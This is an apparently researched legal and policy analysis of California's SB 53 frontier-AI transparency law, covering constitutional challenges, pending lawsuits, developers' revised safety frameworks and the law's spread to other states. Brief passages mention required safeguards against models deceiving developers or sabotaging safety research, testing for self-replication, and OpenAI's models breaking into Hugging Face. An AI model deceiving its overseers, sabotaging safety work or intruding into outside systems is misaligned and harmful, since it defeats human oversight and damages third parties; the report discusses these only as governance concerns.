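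Some legal scholars reply that online companies can now adapt to each state's rules. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* concludes that location tools reduce the burden of differing state laws. In 1997 a federal judge struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required pornography sites to check ages, and noted how much the internet had changed, though that case was about free speech, not interstate commerce. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* likewise argues that a state may regulate online speech from elsewhere even if this imposes significant costs there.

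These replies work better for a chatbot's filters than for a published framework, though publishing one framework for everyone costs a developer little extra.

The challenger would also have to prove its costs. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to do the balancing well. Missing data usually helps the state in a *Pike* case, because the law stands unless the challenger shows that the burden is clearly excessive.

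### Developers with no customers in California

The Singapore company that sells only in Asia has a much better case against SB 53 than a developer with Californian customers, because it has no Californian sales it could stop to avoid the law.

Even in *Ross*, the Supreme Court set apart laws that directly regulate transactions by people with no connection to the state. Its example was *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), about an Illinois law that could block the takeover of a company even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois. According to a memo from the American Innovators Network (2025), which represents start-ups and investors, *Ross* left open whether such disputes belong under the Commerce Clause or under other limits on a state's territorial reach. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) cites several parts of the Constitution to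 argue that some state AI laws may reach too far.

Lower courts have enforced a territorial limit in several cases. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit struck down the part of a California law that required royalties on art sales outside the state. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, stopped Indiana from dictating how out-of-state makers of vaping liquid designed and secured their factories. Both rulings predate *Ross*, but in 2025 the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota drug-pricing law because it controlled prices for sales made outside the state.

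*Legato Vapors* could help a foreign developer challenge Illinois's audits, which examine a company's internal controls wherever they are located. Illinois could answer that Indiana's law in that case prescribed how factories were designed, whereas AI developers write their own frameworks and the auditor checks whether they follow them.

A California judge could avoid the constitutional problem by reading SB 53 narrowly. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court presumed that state laws do not govern events outside California unless the legislature clearly intended them to. It refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to work that non-Californians had done entirely in other states. A judge could similarly limit SB 53 to developers that build models in California or offer them to Californians. SB 53 would then not apply to the Singapore company, but it would still cover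 the Shenzhen company that sells API access in California.

The Harvard Law Review essay defends state AI laws by arguing that they do not purport to regulate conduct wholly outside the state. That is true of New York's law, but true of SB 53 only if a court reads a territorial limit into the statute.

### Extra protection for foreign commerce

The Supreme Court sometimes restricts states more when they regulate foreign trade, because a foreign country's dispute with one state can become a dispute with the United States. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), Los Angeles taxed shipping containers that belonged to Japanese companies and carried only international cargo, though Japan already taxed their full value. The court struck down the tax because it created a risk of double taxation and could prevent the federal government from speaking "with one voice" on foreign trade.

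SB 53 does not tax the Shenzhen company, and publishing a report in California does not stop it from giving Chinese regulators a different one. The company might argue that the United States needs one national policy on Chinese AI. But someone could make a similar argument against any state rule that affects imports, and the Supreme Court gave that kind of argument much less weight in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994).

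California calculated Barclays's state tax from the worldwide income of its corporate group. Foreign governments protested, and Britain passed a law that allowed retaliation. The Supreme Court upheld the tax because Congress had known about the controversy for years and had not banned the method. The federal executive had also criticised the method, but its policy statements could not override California's tax because they lacked the force of law.

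Barclays also argued that a foreign bank had to do more work to produce the figures. The court rejected this claim too, partly because California accepted reasonable estimates. A Chinese developer might similarly spend more on translation and American lawyers than a company in San Francisco, but *Barclays* suggests that this difference alone wouldn't make SB 53 discriminatory.

California could also point out that Congress knows about the state AI laws and has so far declined to block them. This is weaker evidence of acceptance than in *Barclays*, because Congress has only considered whether to do so since 2025.

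### Conflict with foreign policy

Courts can also strike down a state law that interferes with federal foreign policy. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, now Myanmar. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court invalidated the Massachusetts law because the law undermined the president's ability to bargain with Burma's government.

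*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to SB 53 because it also involved a California disclosure law. California required insurers to publish details of policies they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could claim unpaid money. The president had agreed with Germany to handle claims through a foundation and encourage voluntary disclosure. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that California's law interfered with that policy, although the agreement did not mention state disclosure laws.

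The Shenzhen company would need to identify a comparable federal policy. US export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and a federal order removes DeepSeek from civilian agencies. A Chinese developer could publish its safety framework without undermining either measure, and federal officials might find the framework useful.

The president's executive order against "onerous" state AI laws favours lighter rules, but its stated concern is American companies' ability to compete. Excusing Chinese developers from SB 53 while American ones comply would put the American ones at a further disadvantage. In any case, *Barclays* makes it hard to treat the order as overriding state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court also refused to let a presidential memorandum alone displace state law, and described the executive agreements in cases like *Garamendi* as a narrow category.

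SB 53's redaction provision also reduces the risk of conflict. According to AGORA, a developer may redact a published document to comply with any federal or state law, so it could leave out any part of a report covered by a federal secrecy rule. The provision does not mention foreign law, so the Shenzhen company could not rely on a Chinese secrecy rule alone.

No known agreement between the United States and China lets Chinese developers keep their safety practices secret. If the two governments agreed to exchange incident reports confidentially and leave publication to each developer's own government, the Shenzhen company would have an argument like the insurers' in *Garamendi*.

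A court order blocking sales of a Chinese model would be legally riskier for California than a fine for a missing report, because it would look more like a trade sanction. A law aimed only at Chinese companies would be riskier still. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit struck down a California law that gave heirs of Armenian genocide victims more time to sue insurers, even though the law conflicted with no specific federal policy. The court thought California was mainly expressing a view on foreign affairs. SB 53 treats a developer in Shenzhen the same as one in San Francisco, so that precedent is unlikely to apply.

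### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually let a state require companies to disclose plain facts about their products. They generally apply intermediate scrutiny to other commercial speech, so the state needs a substantial interest and a rule that directly serves it. If the required speech is not commercial, courts often apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must then show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

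In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit concluded that a California reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*). Social media companies had to report how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other categories. The court treated these reports as noncommercial speech on controversial topics and applied strict scrutiny (Midpage, *X Corp. v. Bonta*).

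A more recent Ninth Circuit ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (9 November 2026), bears more directly on SB 53. The court considered two California laws on climate disclosure. One of them, SB 253, requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions. The court left in place the duty to report emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy, comparing it to product warnings for investors, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The court found the duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers probably unconstitutional.

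It reached the same conclusion about all of SB 261, which requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change. To write those reports, companies must predict future laws and lawsuits and judge how climate change should influence their strategy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, one of the three judges partly dissented, and the losing side can seek further review.

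SB 53 requires both kinds of speech. Developers must disclose a model's release date, its supported languages and the results of completed tests, which are facts about their own product. They must also report incidents that have already happened. These duties resemble the emissions reporting that the court allowed.

The framework is more vulnerable because its risk thresholds and planned responses rest on predictions and value judgements like those in SB 261. A developer could also argue that catastrophic AI risk is politically contested and that California chose how to define it. Risk assessment summaries fall in between because they combine test results with estimates of what might happen.

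California would reply that the framework concerns the safety of a product the company builds and usually sells, so it is more closely tied to commerce than a company's opinion on climate policy is. It would add that developers choose their own thresholds and don't have to endorse the state's view. Both points are reasonable, but *Sanchez* makes them less certain to succeed.

The Shenzhen company may not be able to use this defence. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The company could reply that it publishes for customers in the United States. An American developer is the more likely challenger because it doesn't face this problem. If it won an injunction, it might be the only developer protected, because the Supreme Court limited nationwide injunctions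 in 2025. But judges in later cases, including those against foreign companies, would look to a published appeals-court opinion for guidance.

### Lawsuits over state AI laws up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, public reports showed no lawsuits against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and no court rulings on whether they are constitutional. The cases so far concern other kinds of AI law.

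| Case | State law | Main claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI and the Justice Department against Colorado | AI Act, on consequential decisions about people | Equal protection (Justice Department) | Colorado replaced the law on 14 May; no ruling on whether it was constitutional |
| *xAI v. Ellison* | Minnesota's ban on tools that create fake nude images | Free speech | Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on 2 October |
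| *xAI v. Bonta* | California's AB 2013, on training data | Free speech, property and due process | Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November; no decision known |
| *Kohls v. Bonta* | Two California laws on election deepfakes | Free speech; conflict with a federal statute | A district judge struck down both in 2025 |

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours limited regulation, counts Colorado as the first win for the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force. xAI sued over the state's AI law on 9 April, the department joined two weeks later, and the court paused enforcement while the case continued. Colorado rewrote the law before any ruling, as Broadband Breakfast reports, so the win was political and set no precedent.

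The department's argument would also be of little use against SB 53. The department claimed that Colorado's rules on discrimination by AI pushed companies to treat people differently by race or sex and exempted diversity programmes. SB 53 has no rules on discrimination. The executive order had directed the department to use Commerce Clause arguments, but the department's complaint in the most prominent case relied on equal protection.

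The Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudify ban without bringing its own case (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). A district judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The Eighth Circuit then blocked the law while the lawsuit continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Minnesota's law restricts what a tool can produce, so a final ruling would offer little guidance on laws requiring safety reports.

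In November the department created another AI task force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement. Its job is to police misuse of AI, not to challenge state laws.

The business groups in the climate case also brought a Commerce Clause claim, arguing that California was regulating companies' emissions all over the world. The district court dismissed that claim in February 2025, and the Ninth Circuit's November ruling dealt only with speech. The dismissal is an encouraging but limited precedent for SB 53, because the climate laws cover only American companies that do business in California.

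*xAI v. Bonta* is the pending case closest to SB 53. It challenges AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative models available to Californians, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). xAI requested an injunction, arguing that the law violates its rights to free speech and property and breaches due process. The district court denied the request. California told the Ninth Circuit that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes the free-speech group's brief, which also supports disclosure because the companies control what the public can learn about their systems. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, according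 to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

An appeals-court decision that safety frameworks and risk summaries are noncommercial speech would do more than any other ruling to change which developers these laws can bind. A Commerce Clause ruling for the Singapore company would free only developers with little or no connection to California. A speech ruling could end SB 53's central duties even for companies in San Francisco, and developers would use it against the nearly identical duties in New York and Illinois. If the Ninth Circuit decides in *xAI v. Bonta* that even a summary of training data is not commercial speech, California will find it much harder to defend the framework requirement. A win for California in that case would settle less, because a framework is mostly judgement, whereas a summary of datasets is mostly factual.

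## What developers and other legislatures have done so far

Most large AI developers published safety frameworks before any state required them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. The first versions date from September 2023 to February 2025, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Voluntary safety commitments launched at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 explain the timing better than state law does. Twenty companies signed the commitments, which called for frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Seven of Zhu's twelve developers published theirs that month.

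The number of developers with a framework doesn't seem to have grown since SB 53 took effect. Zhang and colleagues counted twelve in December 2025, and Zhu also counted twelve in September 2026. The law has had a more visible effect on companies that already had frameworks, several of which rewrote theirs.

### What each developer has published

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before California's SB 53 took effect. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company says the new framework will serve as its framework under SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, remains voluntary. It also says that much of the new framework builds on practices it had followed for years.

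OpenAI (2026) announced its own version on 28 May, almost five months after the law took effect. OpenAI designates this document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU's code of practice. Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept an older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework.

Microsoft is headquartered in Washington State but also has offices and staff in California. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft tests any model covered by laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The framework's change log describes the February 2026 revision as an update following the two state laws and the EU code.

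Amazon, also based in Washington State, has not publicly made a similar change. The only version of its framework that Zhu found dates from February 2025. Both companies have many customers and employees in California, so neither sales nor location explains why only Microsoft responded. Amazon may not have trained a model above the threshold, or it may consider its old framework sufficient.

xAI has offices in California, but its parent company, SpaceX, is in Texas. It replaced its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. The date makes the law a likely cause, though Zhu found no statement of xAI's reasons.

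| Developer | Headquarters | First framework | Latest version known | Names SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | California | September 2023 | Compliance framework, July 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | California | December 2023 | Compliance framework, May 2026 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | London; parent in California | May 2024 | April 2026 | Not established |
| Meta | California | February 2025 | April 2026 | Not in its sections on scope and governance |
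| Microsoft | Washington State | February 2025 | February 2026 | Yes |
| Amazon | Washington State | February 2025 | February 2025 | No; it predates the law |
| xAI | Parent in Texas | February 2025, as a draft | June 2026 | Not established |
| Mistral | France | None known | None known | – |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu | China | None known | None known | – |

No developer is known to have written a separate framework for Californians. OpenAI and Microsoft use legal definitions to decide which models their frameworks cover, and neither company limits its framework to users in one state. The market-access theory predicted this, but the evidence for the theory is weak because one public document is also the cheapest choice for a company that complies only because its offices are in California.

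### State law and other causes

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the main alternative explanation for the changes. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that by July 2025, shortly before those duties took effect, Mistral and OpenAI had committed to signing, and that Anthropic said it would sign too. Both the code and SB 53 call for a framework, a yearly review and incident reports, so a company could have written much of its framework to meet either one.

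Some of the wording in developers' frameworks appears to come from the EU code. Harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, is one of the code's four risks, but SB 53 doesn't mention it. Microsoft added it to its framework in February 2026 and Anthropic in March, and OpenAI's compliance framework includes it. The code may not be the only cause, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers had already added sections on manipulation in 2025.

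Other passages follow California's SB 53. OpenAI's definition of losing control of a model includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, the same four crimes the law lists. Anthropic promises to justify material changes to its compliance framework within 30 days, and Zhu found the wording almost identical to the law's.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also contains provisions much like SB 53's. Meta plans to send "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and to let employees report dangers anonymously. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU code, so SB 53 is a more likely source for these provisions than the code. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) nevertheless presents the framework as an update of Meta's original one.

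A legal minimum can also lead a company to do less. Microsoft used to review its framework every six months, according to Zhu, and now promises a review at least every twelve. In its change log, Microsoft says it made this change to align with "regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code require a review once a year but allow more frequent ones.

SB 53 probably determined when some of these documents appeared and supplied several of their clauses. Most of their substance, such as the tests and the levels of risk, developed from the earlier voluntary policies. The law did affect companies' paperwork, but mostly at companies with offices in California.

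### Alleged breaches and unexplained changes

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation under the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the group accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

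OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

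A court would have to decide how freely a company can interpret its own promise. If the clarification materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified version with a justification. OpenAI could answer that it had only explained an existing rule.

The compliance framework that OpenAI published in May gives outsiders less to check. In the section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable. If this document is OpenAI's only framework under SB 53, the company no longer automatically breaks the law when it breaks a stricter promise in its Preparedness Framework, although it still might if it makes a false statement about following that policy.

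Anthropic's arrangement raises the same problem. In December 2025 the company argued that SB 53 would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months later, according to Zhang and colleagues, it dropped from its voluntary policy a promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic announced the change publicly, and SB 53 would have allowed it even in a legally required framework if the company published its reasons.

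Zhu's study is the largest independent review of how developers revise their frameworks, though it measures disclosure, not compliance with SB 53. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions and traced 710 commitments through them, partly using Anthropic's Claude models. For each material change, Zhu assessed whether a reader could learn from the company's own account of the revision what had changed and in which direction.

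xAI published no such accounts, which left eight pairs with 392 material changes. The companies failed to identify 252 of these changes clearly, or 64%. They did not mention 118 of them at all, and for the other 134 they gave only a partial indication, such as the general topic. Across all twelve pairs, companies weakened, removed or moved 230 of the 306 existing commitments that they materially changed.

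These figures did not improve after SB 53 took effect. Companies failed to identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before 2026 and 67% in the five since then. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference. The classifications are also uncertain, because Zhu was the only person who checked them. When two other Claude models classified a sample, they disagreed with Zhu on about a quarter of the judgements about disclosure. Claude also helped assess revisions by its own developer, Anthropic.

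xAI revised its framework again on 30 June 2026. Zhu counted 44 material changes but found no changelog, post or statement explaining them. One change replaced a numerical limit on dishonest answers in a test called MASK with a general promise to judge whether risks were acceptable. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking SB 53, and the statute may define a material change differently. But if the revision was material under the statute and xAI gave no justification within 30 days, it violated the law. Such a violation would be easier to prove than the one alleged against OpenAI, because it would not depend on a disputed test of a model's abilities.

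### Developers outside the United States

Three foreign developers in Zhu's collection had frameworks before SB 53 became law: Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. Naver published a second version in July 2026, but Zhu reports no connection with California. So a foreign developer may publish a framework even if no American state requires it.

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but is not among Zhu's twelve developers. It may still have a framework, because companies that sign the EU code give theirs to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish the full text. A company can therefore do much of the same safety work for Europe without the public disclosure that California requires.

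The four Chinese developers are also missing from Zhu's collection. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. These absences are poor evidence against the market-access theory because none of the four is known to have passed SB 53's computing threshold, and the conduct of a company with no duties under the law doesn't show whether the law would bind it.

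Chinese developers also have domestic reasons to work on these risks. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised a state-backed industry alliance that they would assess models before release, according to Zhang and colleagues. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without publishing the results, so a company may test its models even if it has no public framework.

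China's official guidance covers some of the same dangers as SB 53. A national standards committee, TC260, drafted an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and updated it a year later. The framework addresses the loss of human control over AI and the use of AI to make weapons. Separate TC260 guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and proposes how companies should respond.

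Zhang and colleagues compare these documents with SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code, and see growing agreement on the use of safety frameworks. But the TC260 framework is not binding, and China's regulation so far concentrates on content and security more than on catastrophes. China released the first draft a year before Newsom signed SB 53, so California's law cannot have inspired it.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that China make such frameworks mandatory for frontier developers. If it did, a Chinese company might publish a document much like the one SB 53 requires, but to comply with the Chinese mandate rather than because it has customers in California.

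### How the text spread to other governments

In his signing statement, Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York was the first state to follow California. Its legislature had passed a RAISE Act with definitions, duties and penalties that differed from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. They introduced the amendment in January 2026, and it became law in March. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect".

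New York gave up its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, though it kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Dropping the ban differs from the rise in standards that Vogel described.

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe how SB 53's text also spread through a negotiation between Hochul and the New York legislature. The negotiators could have copied SB 53 even if no developer had yet changed its behaviour. Companies had an interest in matching rules in both states and may have lobbied for them. But showing that Vogel's mechanism was at work would require evidence that companies already preparing to comply with SB 53 persuaded New York to adopt the same rules.

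Illinois drew on the earlier California and New York laws, combining California's whistleblower protections with a reporting deadline and a disclosure statement like New York's. It also added an annual audit, an idea California's legislature had dropped. This is closer to the move toward stricter rules that Vogel described, but Illinois legislators could have made these additions without any pressure from companies.

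Utah, Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills. No foreign law is known to have borrowed SB 53's text. The EU published its code in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, so it can't have copied the finished law. Their similarities may come from the companies' own policies, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, informed the rules in the EU, California and New York.

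### Pressure from companies that already comply

OpenAI comes closest to the behaviour Vogel described. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 2 June 2026, five days after announcing its compliance framework, it proposed a federal law that would codify SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A national rule would make its competitors bear the costs it already bore in California.

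But OpenAI had other reasons to want a federal law. It might prefer one set of rules to three, and Congress was already considering proposals to displace the state laws. The timing fits Vogel's theory but doesn't show that the cost of complying in California changed the company's position.

In August OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and to make developers monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and the company said it had since tightened its security at great cost.

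Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, thought the proposed rules would burden smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established companies, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had also warned in 2025 that young companies often could not absorb the costs of regulation.

Raising rivals' costs is also part of Vogel's explanation. But the exporters he describes pressed their own governments to adopt a foreign standard, while OpenAI made this request to the state that already had the law.

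Anthropic's lobbying is harder to attribute to SB 53, because the company had long advocated a federal framework when it endorsed the bill and had published its own safety policy in 2023. It may gain from rules that bind its competitors, but California's law did not create that interest.

### A comparison that would isolate market access

The developers known to have revised their frameworks for SB 53 all have offices in California, so we can't tell whether they did so to keep Californian customers or because the state has power over their local offices. A better test would compare foreign developers that have many Californian customers with foreign developers that have none, where all of them exceed both of SB 53's thresholds and have no offices or staff in the United States. On a literal reading, SB 53 gives both groups the same duties.

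Researchers could score how fully each company's published framework covered the law's ten topics before and after the company became subject to the law. The effect of access to the Californian market would then be

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the before and after average scores of companies with Californian customers, and B₀ and B₁ are the same averages for companies without them. If the first group's average rose from one topic to eight and the second's from one to three, the estimated effect would be five topics. Subtracting the second group's change removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a new Chinese rule.

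The EU code could still distort the result, because a developer with Californian customers probably has European ones too. Researchers would need to choose companies with similar European sales, or focus on requirements found only in California's law, especially publication of the full framework. They would also need to record earlier voluntary promises, since a company that had signed the Seoul commitments might publish a framework anyway.

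In December 2026, no independent foreign developer was known to exceed both thresholds, so there were no suitable companies to compare. New York's law may allow a simpler test from January 2027. It covers only models with some connection to New York, so researchers could compare two models from the same company. Suppose a Chinese developer with no American office published reports for the models it sold in New York but not for equally large models it sold only in China. The company's location and its own government's rules would be the same for both, so access to foreign customers would be the most likely reason for the difference. If the company also withheld reports for models it sold in Europe but not in New York, that would suggest the reason was access to New York in particular.
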